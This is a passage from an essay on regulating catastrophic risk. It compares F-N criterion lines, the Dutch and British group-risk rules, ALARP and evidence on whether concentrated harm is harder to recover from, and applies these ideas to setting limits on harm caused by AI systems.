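Boyer-Kassem rejects the last condition, because people who take precautions may think that no ordinary benefit can make up for a catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem also objects that the first condition depends only on each option's most likely fatal outcome, and that the proof assumes people can list every possible outcome in advance. The last objection matters for AI because developers may well miss some of the ways a new model could fail.

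Peterson's results count against treating any cap as absolute, but they don't favour capping total harm over capping single incidents. Suppose a medical system would save 1,000 lives a year, but its chance of a large accident is 1 in 9,999, just above a cap of 1 in 10,000. Refusing to release it would be hard to defend, and a total-harm or annual-tail limit could create the same problem. A regulator can avoid this by allowing exceptions that it has to justify, as the Dutch authorities do for chemical plants. The squared score avoids this problem because it is an ordinary use of expected utility.

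Defenders of expected utility theory can go further and argue that a correct measure of harm makes any additional caution unnecessary. If 10,000 deaths in a year do as much harm as 15,000 scattered ones, because hospitals and public services break down, the regulator should count them as 15,000. The rare-disaster system then has an expected harm of 30 a year, which exceeds the total-harm limit of 25. Adding Buchak's weights would make the system look even worse, although all its harm has already been counted.

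*An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) disagrees, arguing that the standard principles are insensitive to rare events. It proposes combining expected utility with a separate term for avoiding unlikely catastrophes, but somebody still has to choose how much weight that term gets.

The expected-utility reply is less helpful than it sounds, because "utility" has two meanings. Thoma explains that many economists use it for whatever numbers describe a person's consistent preferences. In that sense, a squared score can describe a regulator's caution but not justify it. If utility instead measures how bad the deaths are, the regulator needs evidence that 10,000 deaths in a year do more than 500 times as much harm as 20. That evidence has to come mainly from side effects (Section 3). A regulator that has already counted those side effects in the 15,000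 would need another reason for a stricter limit on single incidents, or it would be counting the same harm twice.

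## How do industrial safety rules limit both the size and the frequency of accidents?

Regulators of chemical plants had to set numerical criteria for large accidents before the arguments about risk aversion were settled. They usually use the sliding scale from section 1, which requires larger accidents to be rarer. The Netherlands and the UK have official figures of this kind, although neither treats them as strict legal limits. A sliding scale is a set of single-incident limits, one for each size of accident. If it is steep enough, it can also restrict total deaths at a site.

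### Building an F-N curve

Suppose engineers find three ways a chemical plant could kill people living nearby. A tank fire would kill three people and happen once every 1,000 years on average. An explosion would kill 20 and happen once every 10,000 years. A toxic cloud would kill 200 and happen once every 100,000 years.

An F-N curve shows F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least n people, for each number n. All three accidents kill at least three people, so F(3) is 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.00001 = 0.00111. Only the explosion and the cloud kill more than three, so F(n) is 0.00011 for n from 4 to 20, then 0.00001 from 21 to 200, and zero after that. The curve looks like a staircase that descends to the right. Engineers draw it on logarithmic axes, where each mark is ten times the one before, because the frequencies of the rare accidents would otherwise be too small to see.

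The curve adds up the frequencies, so a company can't make the risk look smaller by dividing it into more categories. If it listed the explosion as ten different explosions, each with a frequency of 1 in 100,000, the curve would stay the same. TU Delft contrasts this with a risk matrix, a chart that grades each event by its likelihood and severity and generally ignores the cumulative effect of several events. On a matrix, each of the ten rarer explosions might get a better grade than the original one.

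### Adding the criterion line

A criterion line sets the highest permitted value of F(n):

F(n) = C/n^α

C is the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person, and α determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as accidents get larger. On logarithmic axes the limit is a straight line, and engineers call α its slope (ignoring the minus sign).

With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times rarer. TU Delft calls this risk neutral, because frequency multiplied by deaths is the same all along the line. With a slope of 2, the accident has to be a hundred times rarer. The usual reason for the steeper slope is public aversion to large accidents, but the surveys in section 4 found little evidence of it.

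A plant meets the criterion if no part of its curve is above the line. Checking the corners of the staircase is enough, as in this table for the invented plant.

| Deaths | Plant's F(n) | Permitted by 0.01/n (slope 1) | Permitted by 0.001/n² (slope 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or more | 1 in 900 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 20 or more | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400,000 |
| 200 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 40 million |

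The plant stays well under the slope-1 line, but its toxic cloud is 400 times too frequent for the slope-2 line. The slope-2 line is the Dutch one, and the slope-1 line passes through the only point for which the UK has an official figure.

### The Dutch line

The Dutch term for the risk of many deaths in one accident is group risk. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Beleidsregel groepsrisicoverantwoording bij provinciale omgevingsvergunningen voor milieubelastende activiteiten* (2023), the province of South Holland's policy for permits, gives three points on the line. A site should have an accident that kills ten or more people at most once in 100,000 years, one that kills 100 or more at most once in 10 million years, and one that kills 1,000 or more at most once in a billion years. All three points fit C = 0.001 and α = 2.

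For routes that carry dangerous goods, the permitted frequencies are ten times higher but apply per kilometre. A longer route can therefore have more accidents in total and still meet the criterion on every kilometre.

In 1993 the responsible minister defined the line as a value for authorities to consider when they decide whether a development is acceptable. It has kept that role and has never been a hard limit. Since January 2024, under the country's new Environment Act, national rules have relied instead on "attention areas" around hazardous activities. These are places where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors, not counting extremely unlikely accidents.

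LPVL's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a briefing by a Dutch network of safety specialists, gives two reasons for the change. An evaluation had found that F-N curves didn't fit well with how officials and residents think about risk. The government also wanted planners to discuss safety at the start of a project, and the old test often came too late for that. Authorities still have to take group risk into account within an attention area, as Omgevingsweb notes, but they no longer have to compare a curve with the line.

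South Holland, which has a lot of people and chemical industry, has decided to keep doing so. If a plant is above the line, the province recalculates the risk without counting workers at neighbouring hazardous sites, and then again with extra safety measures. If the plant is still above the line, the province decides whether the risk is acceptable anyway. It doesn't require the plant to get below the line as long as the company uses the best available techniques, and it aims to stop the risk from increasing. The invented plant might therefore get a permit despite its toxic cloud.

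Practice varies elsewhere, and a municipal rule published on Officiële bekendmakingen (2026), the government's site for official notices, still defines a calculated group risk. In *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes*, Den Breejen (2025) observes that authorities often consider group risk when deciding whether new buildings near transport routes need extra protection, and questions whether this makes sense.

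### The British figure

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, proposes that the risk of a single accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company runs at one location.

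HSE took the figure from a government decision about Canvey Island, on the Thames, which had a cluster of hazardous industrial installations. After some improvements, ministers judged the risk to people living nearby to be just tolerable. The figure therefore has some democratic backing, but it reflects what one government would tolerate in one place. HSE describes its criteria as guidelines to interpret with common sense, and warns that this criterion may not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium.

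A single point doesn't determine a line, so HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, assumed a slope of 1, which gives 0.01/n. It also stated that HSE's policy was not to enforce risk reduction where the only concern was societal risk, the risk of accidents with many deaths. Companies were to make cheap improvements voluntarily. HSE has since withdrawn that guidance, but the 2001 framework is still in use. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was republishing the framework online and did not intend to change its principles. Burnup and Smith, two safety consultants, describe the framework as widely used in industry.

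At 50 deaths, the Dutch line permits one accident in 2.5 million years, so it is 500 times as strict as the British figure. In *Risk Criteria*, a consultant's guide for the oil, gas and petrochemical industries, Lewis (2007) found that regulators' lines differed by a factor of more than 100, and thought the Dutch one so restrictive that its merits were open to question. Public attitudes to explosions surely don't differ that much between the two countries. Part of the gap probably reflects how the lines are used, since a country can set a much stricter line if exceeding it only starts a discussion.

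### What a line does to the total

Adding up F(n) for every n on an F-N curve also gives the expected number of deaths a year, because the sum counts each accident once per death. An accident that kills three people counts towards F(1), F(2) and F(3). For the invented plant, the sum is 3 × 0.00111 + 17 × 0.00011 + 180 × 0.00001 = 0.007 deaths a year. Multiplying each accident's deaths by its frequency and adding the results gives the same answer.

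A slope-1 line doesn't hold expected deaths per year to a consistent level. Suppose the line allows accidents that kill n or more people 1/n times a year, which is far too lenient for a real plant but makes the arithmetic easy. A site whose curve follows the line up to 1,000 deaths just passes, with expected deaths of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/1,000, or about 7.5 a year. A site whose only type of accident kills 100 people once in 100 years also just passes, but its curve touches the line at a single point and its expected deaths are 1 a year. If the first site's curve could continue to a million deaths, its total would rise to about 14 a year, and the total has no ceiling unless somebody sets a maximum accident size.

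HSE's withdrawn guidance turned the British figure into a total in much this way, setting a boundary of 75,000 for a site's "potential loss of life", another term for expected deaths. The number makes sense as deaths per million years, because adding up 0.01/n for every n from 1 to 1,000 gives 0.075 deaths a year. But a plant can be below this boundary and still fail the original criterion. If its only type of accident kills 50 people once in 700 years, the total is below the boundary, but the accident is about seven times as frequent as the criterion allows.

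A slope-2 line keeps a site's total expected deaths below 1.65 times C, however large the accidents get, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on never reaches 1.65. On the Dutch line, that limit would be about one death in 600 years.

This protection has two gaps. The Dutch line starts at ten deaths, so a plant that killed one neighbour every 20 years would not exceed it. The line also applies to each site separately. Even if it were extended down to one death, a thousand sites that met it would cause up to 1.6 deaths a year, and 10,000 sites would cause up to 16.

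The same problem arises with any limit that applies to part of a system. Haugen and Rausand's *Risk acceptance criteria* quotes a Norwegian petroleum industry rule that allows each type of accident to disable an installation's main safety functions less than once in 10,000 years. An installation with nine types of accident, each just within the limit, could lose those functions about once in 1,100 years.

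A company can avoid this by setting one limit for all its facilities together and dividing it among them. In an example from Lewis, a company decides that it might not survive if accidents killing ten or more people happened more than once in 10 years, or accidents killing 100 or more happened more than once in 300 years. Those two points give a slope of about 1.5. If the company has 30 facilities, each gets a thirtieth of the permitted frequency, so the limit at each facility is one accident killing ten or more people in 300 years.

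Direct limits on expected deaths are much less common. Lewis considered them extremely rare in these industries and apparently knew of none. One reason is that expected deaths don't measure the size of accidents. Another is that comparing designs by expected deaths often favours whichever has the fewest workers on site. France comes closer to limiting total harm from new rail and similar transport systems. Haugen and Rausand describe a rule that such a system must be at least as safe overall as any equivalent existing one, even if particular risks are distributed differently.

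### Can a criterion line contradict itself?

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether a plant passes depends only on the worst point of its curve, which is why the sites with 7.5 and 1 expected deaths got the same result.

The inconsistency appears when a regulator combines two systems. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example in which F(n), the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people, is limited to 1/n for each system. System A has 0.1 accidents a year, each killing 10 people, and system B has 0.01 accidents a year, each killing 100. A system's score is its highest ratio of F(n) to the limit, so a score of 1 is just tolerable. A scores 0.1 × 10 = 1, and B scores 0.01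 × 100 = 1.

If each is just tolerable alone, both together should be just tolerable under their combined limit of 2/n. But the combined frequency of accidents killing ten or more people is 0.11 against a limit of 0.2, which gives a score of 0.55. At 100 deaths the score is 0.5. The pair now seems to be well within the limit, even though the accidents are the same.

If each plant had 20% more accidents, each would fail on its own, but together they would score 0.66 and pass. A company could therefore get two failing plants approved by merging them on paper. Keeping the limit at 1/n for the merged plants wouldn't solve this, because two plants that pass separately would then fail together, with a score of 1.1.

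Evans and Verlander would instead limit expected disutility, meaning the average harm from accidents. In a version that Rheinberger and Treich give, the regulator raises each accident's death toll to a power, as in section 5, multiplies the result by the accident's frequency, and adds up the scores. With a power of 1.2, A scores about 1.6, B scores about 2.5 and the two together score 4.1. Because the scores are added, the total doesn't depend on where one plant ends and the next begins.

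HSE acknowledges that F-N curves have drawbacks, but has found them helpful "in the absence of much else", if people use them sensibly. South Holland argues more specifically that a calculation for a particular site shows which accident scenarios contribute most to the risk and how much each safety measure would help. This is a good reason to draw the curve, but it doesn't show that a plant should pass or fail based on the curve's worst point.

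The alternative also has problems. Somebody has to choose the power, and the regulator needs a probability for every possible death toll. According to Rheinberger and Treich, Tim Bedford argued in 2013 that Evans and Verlander's way of estimating those probabilities breaks down for rare events with very many deaths, which matter most here. Still, Rheinberger and Treich agree with the critics' main point that criterion lines are poorly grounded in theory. HSE's withdrawn guidance had also moved in this direction, telling inspectors to rely on expected deaths because research had cast doubt on formulas that give large accidents extra weight.

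The consistency test assumes that the harm from one accident doesn't depend on what else happens that year. This is reasonable for a limit on single incidents. It is less convincing if the regulator is worried about years with very high total harm, because two systems that could fail together are then more dangerous as a pair than their separate scores indicate. Scoring the disutility of each accident separately would leave out this extra danger, just as squaring the deaths in each incident did in section 5.

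### A limit for the whole country

The Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, TAW, proposed a criterion for the yearly total across the country:

E + kσ ≤ 100β

E is the expected number of deaths a year, σ is the standard deviation of the yearly toll and k is 3. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary and beneficial the activity is. TU Delft lists values of 100 for mountain climbing, 1 for driving a car, 0.1 for flooding and 0.01 for living near a factory. The limit is therefore 100 for driving and 1 for the factory. TAW based these values on accident statistics, assuming that society has accepted the risks people live with. This assumption is generous, because people may live with a risk they don't know about or can't do anything about.

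The standard deviation makes the rule stricter about large accidents. A 1-in-100 chance of one death and a 1-in-10,000 chance of 100 deaths both have 0.01 expected deaths a year, but the standard deviation is about 0.1 for the single death and 1.0 for the 100 deaths. With k at 3, the single death scores about 0.31 and the 100 deaths about 3.01. TU Delft's table gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, because its variance formula doesn't square the number of deaths.

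The three example systems from section 1 also have equal expected deaths, and this is how they score.

| System | Expected deaths (E) | Standard deviation (σ) | E + 3σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steady | 20 | 4.5 | 33 |
| Faulty-update | 20 | 199 | 617 |
| Rare-disaster | 20 | 447 | 1,360 |

When β is 1, only the steady system scores below the limit of 100. Like the annual-tail limit in section 1, the rule excludes the faulty-update system because it applies to the year's total. It would also exclude a steady system that killed about 800 people a year, which would score about 885 but which the annual-tail limit would allow.

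The drawback is that the rule counts deaths in a single accident far more heavily than separate deaths. A system that causes separate, independent deaths could kill about 74 people a year and still pass, but one whose only possible accident kills 10,000 people could have that accident only once in about 90,000 years, or 0.11 expected deaths a year. The rule permits nearly 700 times as many expected deaths in the first case. The side effects of large accidents would have to be enormous to justify that ratio, and a regulator who doubted they were could choose a smaller k.

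To apply the criterion to individual sites, a regulator has to divide it up. Suppose there are M sites, each with the same small probability p of an accident that kills n people, and they fail independently. The standard deviation of the national toll is then about n√(Mp). For rare, large accidents, E is small enough to ignore, so the criterion becomes 3n√(Mp) ≤ 100β. Rearranging this gives

p ≤ (100β / (3√M))² / n²

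This is a criterion line with a slope of 2, because the standard deviation is proportional to the number of deaths but only to the square root of their probability. With 1,000 sites and β at 0.03, C is 0.001, which is exactly the Dutch line. The exact match depends on the inputs, so it shows that the line is consistent with the national criterion but doesn't show that either is right.

The Dutch line doesn't change with the number of sites, so the national risk can grow as sites are added. By the same calculation, if the number of sites grew from 1,000 to 4,000 and each stayed on the same line, 3σ for the country would double from 3 to 6. Keeping it at 3 would require cutting C to 0.00025.

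Shared faults matter much more. If all 1,000 sites used the same defective valve and failed on the same day, 3σ would be about 95 instead of 3, even though each site's own curve would be unchanged. To bring 3σ back to 3, each site would have to fail 1,000 times less often.

### Individual risk and the duty to go further

Both countries also limit individual risk. The Dutch limit is legally binding. At a home or school near a hazardous site, a person's chance of being killed by an accident at the site must be no more than 1 in a million per year. The calculation assumes that the person stands outdoors, unprotected, all year.

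If an explosion that would kill everyone in a nearby street has a frequency of one in a million years, each resident's risk is just within the individual-risk limit, whether 10 people live there or 1,000. The Dutch line permits the explosion if 10 people would die, but if 1,000 would die, the explosion is 1,000 times too frequent. Here, the line is the stricter rule if there would be 32 or more victims. The individual-risk limit, rather than the line, rules out the plant that kills one neighbour every 20 years, unless the risk is spread over at least 50,000 people.

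TAW's approach to flood defences applies whichever of three rules is strictest. In a TU Delft example with 100 flood-prone areas, the individual-risk limit allows each area to flood once in 10,000 years. The slope-2 line, which lowers the allowed frequency with the square of the number of deaths, is stricter for any flood that would kill more than 33 people, with C set at 0.11. The third rule weighs the cost of stronger dikes against the damage they would prevent.

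Britain's individual limits are looser, at 1 in 1,000 per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public. HSE says they "rarely bite", because most industries do far better. It is stricter about new housing near existing plants, since refusing permission is much cheaper than rebuilding a chemical plant. It advises against significant developments where the risk is above 10 in a million.

Most of the pressure on British companies comes from a different legal duty, to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which safety engineers usually call ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). Lewis calls it a common misconception that any risk below the intolerable level meets this standard. A company must identify what else it could do to reduce the risk and do it, unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

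For the invented plant, suppose a new containment system would prevent the toxic cloud, which accounts for 0.002 expected deaths a year. Over 25 years, the system would save 0.05 lives on average. HSE's withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008, so the benefit is worth £82,500. But for risks close to the intolerable level, the guidance also mentioned a suggested upper limit on cost of 10 times the benefit. At that ratio, the company would have to install the system if it cost less than £825,000.

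This gives a regulator another way to be stricter about large accidents. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes the principle that judgments about gross disproportion should reflect the risk of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". An inspector could therefore demand more spending per life saved to prevent the toxic cloud than the tank fire, without using a steeper line. HSE didn't settle how quickly the ratio should rise, so two inspectors could reasonably disagree about the same plant.

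The duty also reduces total harm, because it applies to small accidents as well as large ones and doesn't end at a fixed level of risk. But it sets no maximum risk, so under the duty alone a very dangerous plant could keep running if every possible improvement were too expensive. HSE's framework therefore includes an unacceptable region, where HSE would rule out an activity whatever its benefits unless the company can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to continue.

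## Is harm that comes all at once harder to recover from?

The best reason to be stricter about large disasters is that they cause further harm (sections 3 and 5). Hospitals, builders, insurers and courts can each handle only so much at once, and when they are overloaded, people are harmed who would otherwise have been all right. The evidence for this is good for hospitals but much weaker for whole economies. However, the overload depends on how much harm arrives within a few days or months, not directly on how many incidents cause it.

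### A thousand casualties

Suppose a city's hospitals can treat 100 seriously injured people a day. Patients treated on the day of their injury have a 10% chance of dying, and the rest have a 40% chance. Nobody can move patients to another city. The table shows how many of 1,000 casualties die, depending on how their arrivals are spread over time.

| How the casualties arrive | Treated | Deaths |
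| --- | --- | --- |
| One city, evenly over a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| One city, evenly over a week | 700 | 190 |
| One city, one day, from one explosion | 100 | 370 |
| One city, one day, from 1,000 separate accidents | 100 | 370 |
| Ten cities, one day, 100 in each | 1,000 | 100 |
| The same, with half of each city's hospital capacity out of action | 500 | 250 |

The explosion kills 270 more people than the same injuries would if they were spread over a year. But 1,000 separate accidents on the same day kill just as many, so the extra deaths here come from the injuries being close together in time and place. The last row adds damage to an essential institution, as might happen if a cyberattack both caused the injuries and shut down the hospitals' computers.

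A single-incident limit could stop the explosion, but not the separate accidents. A limit on yearly casualties treats 1,000 casualties in a day the same as 1,000 over the year. A limit on yearly deaths does better if the regulator's estimate includes the people who die for lack of treatment.

### Hospitals under strain

The COVID-19 pandemic gave researchers a chance to measure this effect. In *Association between caseload surge and COVID-19 survival in 558 U.S. hospitals*, Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied 144,116 patients admitted between March and August 2020. They ranked each hospital in each month by its number of COVID patients, weighted by how ill they were, relative to its normal number of beds.

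The odds of dying were 11% higher in the band just above the middle than in the less busy half, 42% higher between the 90th and 95th percentiles, and twice as high in the busiest 1%. Doubling the odds would raise a patient's risk of dying from 15% in a quiet month to about 26%. The study estimates that strain on hospitals may account for 5,868 of the 25,344 deaths, or 23%. The true figure could be lower, because the busiest hospitals may also have had sicker patients in ways that the records didn't show.

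The problem didn't go away with experience. According to CIDRAP's *Hospital caseload strain may have contributed to 1 in 5 COVID deaths*, a study of 620 US hospitals during the Delta wave of 2021 found a similar effect in both small and large hospitals. The effect also seems to begin well before hospitals are full. *Hospital load and increased COVID-19 related mortality in Israel* (Rossman, Meir and colleagues, 2021) found higher mortality even when the national load was only moderately heavy.

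The evidence is less clear for other patients. McAlister, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, looked at five common conditions, including strokes and heart failure, in two Canadian provinces. As hospitals filled up, COVID patients became more likely to die, but patients with the other conditions did not. This suggests that hospitals can protect some kinds of care during a surge. But the busiest hospitals also admitted a smaller share of patients who were older, came from rural areas or had several illnesses, and the study would miss any deaths among people who were never admitted.

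*Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) avoids that gap by using deaths from all causes. Its model predicts 12,000 excess deaths over two weeks if US intensive care units are 75% full, and 80,000 if they are more than 100% full. That is nearly seven times as many deaths for about a third more patients. It doesn't show that overcrowding caused the additional deaths, because the count includes deaths from COVID itself, and a severe wave both fills hospitals and kills people.

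A COVID wave also consists of a huge number of separate infections, so these studies support limiting how much harm arrives in a short period. They give little support to limiting only single incidents.

### Builders and insurers

Repairs can run into the same problem. *An adaptive regional input-output model* (Hallegatte, 2008) simulated Louisiana's economy after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The storm did $107 billion of direct damage, and the model put the total cost at $149 billion, including the storm's effects on the rest of the economy. In simulations of other possible disasters in the state, total losses grew faster than direct damage once the damage passed $50 billion. Above $200 billion, the total was twice the direct damage.

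In this model, two Katrinas far enough apart for a full recovery would do $214 billion of direct damage and cost $298 billion in total. A single disaster with the same direct damage would cost more than $400 billion. These simulated figures depended heavily on how much the construction industry could raise its output after a disaster.

*The Economics of Natural Disasters* (Hallegatte and Przyluski, 2010) explains why builders matter so much. If a family's destroyed home could be rebuilt in a day, the family would lose roughly what the rebuilding costs, but if the work takes a year, they also lose a year of housing. After a chemical explosion in Toulouse in 2001, glaziers came from all over France, but there still weren't enough, so repairs took longer and cost more.

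On the other hand, a disaster can put idle people to work. Only half of the construction workers in south Florida had jobs when Hurricane Andrew hit in 1992, which left many free to help rebuild. Mild disasters can even raise output for a while. The size at which a disaster becomes hard to recover from therefore depends on how busy people already are, so a regulator can't set one threshold for every case.

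A single disaster can also cost more than an insurer can pay. Hurricane Katrina led to 1.75 million private insurance claims costing more than $40 billion, and exhausted the federal flood insurance programme, according to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007). The private industry as a whole could absorb its losses. Swiss Re's *15 years after Katrina* puts the insured losses from each of the ten largest hurricanes at between 2.3% and 11.3% of the capital of US property and casualty insurers. But a company with most of its customers in one area can lose a far larger share of its capital, and several insurers failed after Hurricane Andrew.

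Many small claims can bankrupt an insurer as easily as one large claim if they arrive together. An insurer that covered every hospital using the faulty-update system from section 1 would face claims for 2,000 deaths in the bad year. At the $8 million per life used in section 3, those claims would total $16 billion, even if a court treated each death as a separate incident.

### Do economies recover?

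National economies seem to recover from most large disasters. *Catastrophic Natural Disasters and Economic Growth* (Cavallo, Galiani and colleagues, 2013) compared countries hit by large disasters with weighted mixes of unaffected countries. Only extremely large disasters reduced output in the long run. That result came from two earthquakes, in Iran and Nicaragua, that were followed by revolutions, which may have caused most of that loss.

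But GDP can leave out what people have lost. As Hallegatte and Przyluski explain, it counts rebuilding as production. A country that spends a year replacing ruined houses might produce as much as usual but have no more houses than before the disaster. GDP also doesn't measure the loss of life.

Regional data show more lasting damage. Costa and Hooley (2025), in *The macroeconomic implications of extreme weather events*, studied more than 1,600 regions in 31 countries. The most severe events cut a region's GDP by 2.2%, and it was still about 1.7% lower after five years. In an earlier draft, they estimated the effect at 1.6% for severe disasters and 0.5% for moderate ones. That gap may not be due to the harm coming all at once. If a severe disaster affects three times as many people as a moderate one, three moderate disasters would do about as much damage in total.

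*On the GDP Effects of Severe Physical Hazards* (Bodenstein and Scaramucci, 2024) suggests that smaller disasters deserve more attention. It used data from 98 countries and found that the costliest tenth of events lowered GDP by 0.5% for several years. The rest lowered it by only 0.1% at first, but the loss grew to about the same size after ten years. If this is right, the smaller events cause most of the long-run damage, because there are nine times as many of them. The result is surprising, though, and the growing loss could partly reflect later disasters in the same countries.

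People can recover surprisingly well too. Hurricane Katrina destroyed more than 200,000 homes, but *The Economic Impact of Hurricane Katrina on its Victims* (Deryugina, Kawano and Levitt, 2018) found from tax returns that the victims' incomes overtook those of people in similar cities within a few years. The victims earned $2,300 less in the year after the storm but had closed the gap by 2007, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *New Orleans Times-Picayune features paper on Hurricane Katrina victims* (2018). These figures cover only the incomes of people who survived.

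### Help from elsewhere

The gains after Katrina were largest for people who left New Orleans and never came back, as the AEA notes in a summary. They could stay away because other cities still had homes and jobs. People in Houston might not gain from moving after a hurricane, according to the same summary, because Houston had a much stronger economy than New Orleans to begin with.

Concentrating harm in one place can therefore make recovery either harder or easier. In the table of casualties, spreading the injured over ten cities saved 270 lives, since each city had its own hospitals. But glaziers could travel to Toulouse only because most windows in the rest of France were intact. If a faulty AI update hit every hospital in a country on the same day, each hospital might have enough beds for its own patients, but all the hospitals would need help from the same few engineers.

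Some losses also make other losses harder to repair. A 1989 earthquake closed the bridge between San Francisco and Oakland for a month, and Hallegatte and Przyluski point out that the cost of repairing a bridge like this doesn't indicate how much its closure costs the region. After Katrina, New Orleans struggled to rebuild partly because it had too little health care to attract workers. Stefánsson similarly notes that some losses destabilise society more than others, and are often catastrophic for that reason.

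An AI system that controls a power grid may need a stricter limit than an AI medical assistant with the same number of direct victims, because a blackout would also disable the hospitals, pumps and phones that people need in an emergency. A regulator who counts only immediate deaths would miss this further harm. The same reasoning would apply if hundreds of small faults caused the blackout rather than one large one.

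### When disasters follow one another

A run of moderate events can overwhelm a town as well. Suppose builders can repair 100 houses a month, and each storm damages 600. The number of months that each house is out of use, added up over all the houses, gives a measure of the harm:

- Four storms six months apart cost 7,200 house-months, because the town finishes its repairs just before each new storm.
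- Four storms three months apart cost 18,000, because unfinished repairs pile up.
- One storm that damages all 2,400 houses costs 28,800.

The single storm does the most harm, but the four storms in quick succession do two and a half times as much harm as the well-spaced ones. If a storm kept coming every three months, the backlog would grow by 300 houses each time and the town would never catch up.

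A limit of 1,000 damaged houses per incident would rule out only the single large storm. A limit of 2,000 houses in any 12 months would also rule out the quick succession, because those four storms come within nine months. Neither limit would rule out the well-spaced storms, which is reasonable if the aim is to leave time for repairs. Reducing the total damage as well would require a separate limit.

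*Exploring recovery complexity in the context of consecutive disasters* (Buijs, Sauer and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which a second disaster struck before people had recovered from the first. In Nepal, a 2015 earthquake weakened buildings, which in some cases made the damage from floods two years later up to 300% worse. In Haiti, 33,000 victims of the 2010 earthquake were still living in camps more than a decade later, when another major earthquake struck and a tropical cyclone followed within days.

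Repeated disasters also harm mental health more severely, and for longer, than a single one, according to a study in *The Lancet Public Health* reported in *Repeated Climate Disasters Create a Psychological Impact That Worsens Over Time*.

*Understanding the distributional effects of recurrent floods in the Philippines* (Sauer, Walsh and colleagues, 2025) modelled households between 2000 and 2018 and estimated that incomplete recovery raised their total loss of consumption and well-being by 40%. Low-income households lost the most well-being overall, but incomplete recovery made the most difference to middle-income households.

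Recovery may also stop altogether beyond some point. In the model in *Why economic dynamics matter in assessing climate change damages*, losses stay moderate only if disasters are mild and infrequent enough that a country can afford to rebuild. Hallegatte and Przyluski describe how a poor region hit by regular disasters can end up spending everything on repairs and have nothing left for new roads or schools.

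Regulators who assess each disaster separately could easily overlook how one disaster makes it harder to cope with the next. In *Why we can no longer ignore consecutive disasters* (2020), de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues warn that existing scientific models and policies can't properly assess such risks. AI rules that apply to one incident at a time could have the same problem. Repeated cyberattacks on hospitals or power companies are probably the closest AI equivalent, since each attack could use up staff and spare equipment that the victims need for the next. A medical assistant that gives bad advice to one patient every few weeks is much less likely to exhaust anyone's capacity to recover.

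### Disasters that lead to reform

One advantage of large disasters over scattered deaths is that people notice them. In 1976, a chemical plant near the Italian town of Seveso released a cloud of dioxin. It killed nobody at the time but contaminated the area, and in 1982 the European Community adopted common rules on major chemical accidents, known as the Seveso directive. European governments extended the rules after later disasters, including the one in Toulouse. Austria also tightened its fire-safety rules after the Kaprun fire (section 1).

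Scattered deaths can continue for years before anyone finds the cause. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004, when its maker withdrew it after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Heart attacks are so common that a doctor could hardly have told from one patient's heart attack that the drug had caused it. An AI medical assistant's dosing errors could go unnoticed in much the same way.

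This is a good reason to look harder for diffuse harm, but it doesn't make rare disasters much more acceptable. If the operator of the rare-disaster system from section 1 would shut it down for good after its first disaster, there is about a 9.5% chance of that disaster over 50 years, and the expected toll is about 950 deaths. If the operator would keep running it, the expected toll is 1,000. Shutting it down prevents few deaths because most of the expected harm comes from the first disaster.

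The lesson would be more useful if hundreds of other dams used similar software and their operators fixed it too. But those operators could learn the same thing from a near miss, without 10,000 deaths. Reform isn't guaranteed either. Buijs and colleagues suggest that a second disaster can hinder positive changes after the first.

The steady system would kill 1,000 people over 50 years, but only about 100 if a regulator noticed the pattern of deaths after five years and stopped it. When harm comes in many small incidents, people can learn from the early ones if somebody collects the data.

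### Harm that nobody can recover from

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. He thinks the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he expects most people to disagree. If some people survive, they might eventually rebuild civilisation, and humanity could continue for an extremely long time.

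The two wars have almost the same death count. In a population of 8 billion, the first would kill 7.92 billion people and the second would kill everyone, about 1% more. Under section 1's limit of 25 expected deaths a year, a system whose only danger was the first war could have a yearly chance of about 1 in 317 million of causing it. If its only danger was the second war, the limit would be 1 in 320 million. The number of deaths would also be zero in every year after an extinction.

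The other two limits in section 1 are far too weak here, since both would allow a 1-in-20,000 chance each year of killing everyone, which amounts to 400,000 expected deaths a year.

Adding people who would never be born to the death count would change little in practice. If they outnumbered the present population by 100 to one, extinction would count for about 100 times as much, and the limit of 25 would permit a yearly chance of extinction of only about 1 in 32 billion, rather than 1 in 320 million. But nobody can measure that difference for a new AI system. It would be more useful for a regulator to ask separately whether a system has any credible way of causing permanent harm, and to demand much stronger evidence of safety if it does. OpenAI's criterion of "irremediable" harm (section 2) is a step in that direction, although it also covers much smaller disasters.

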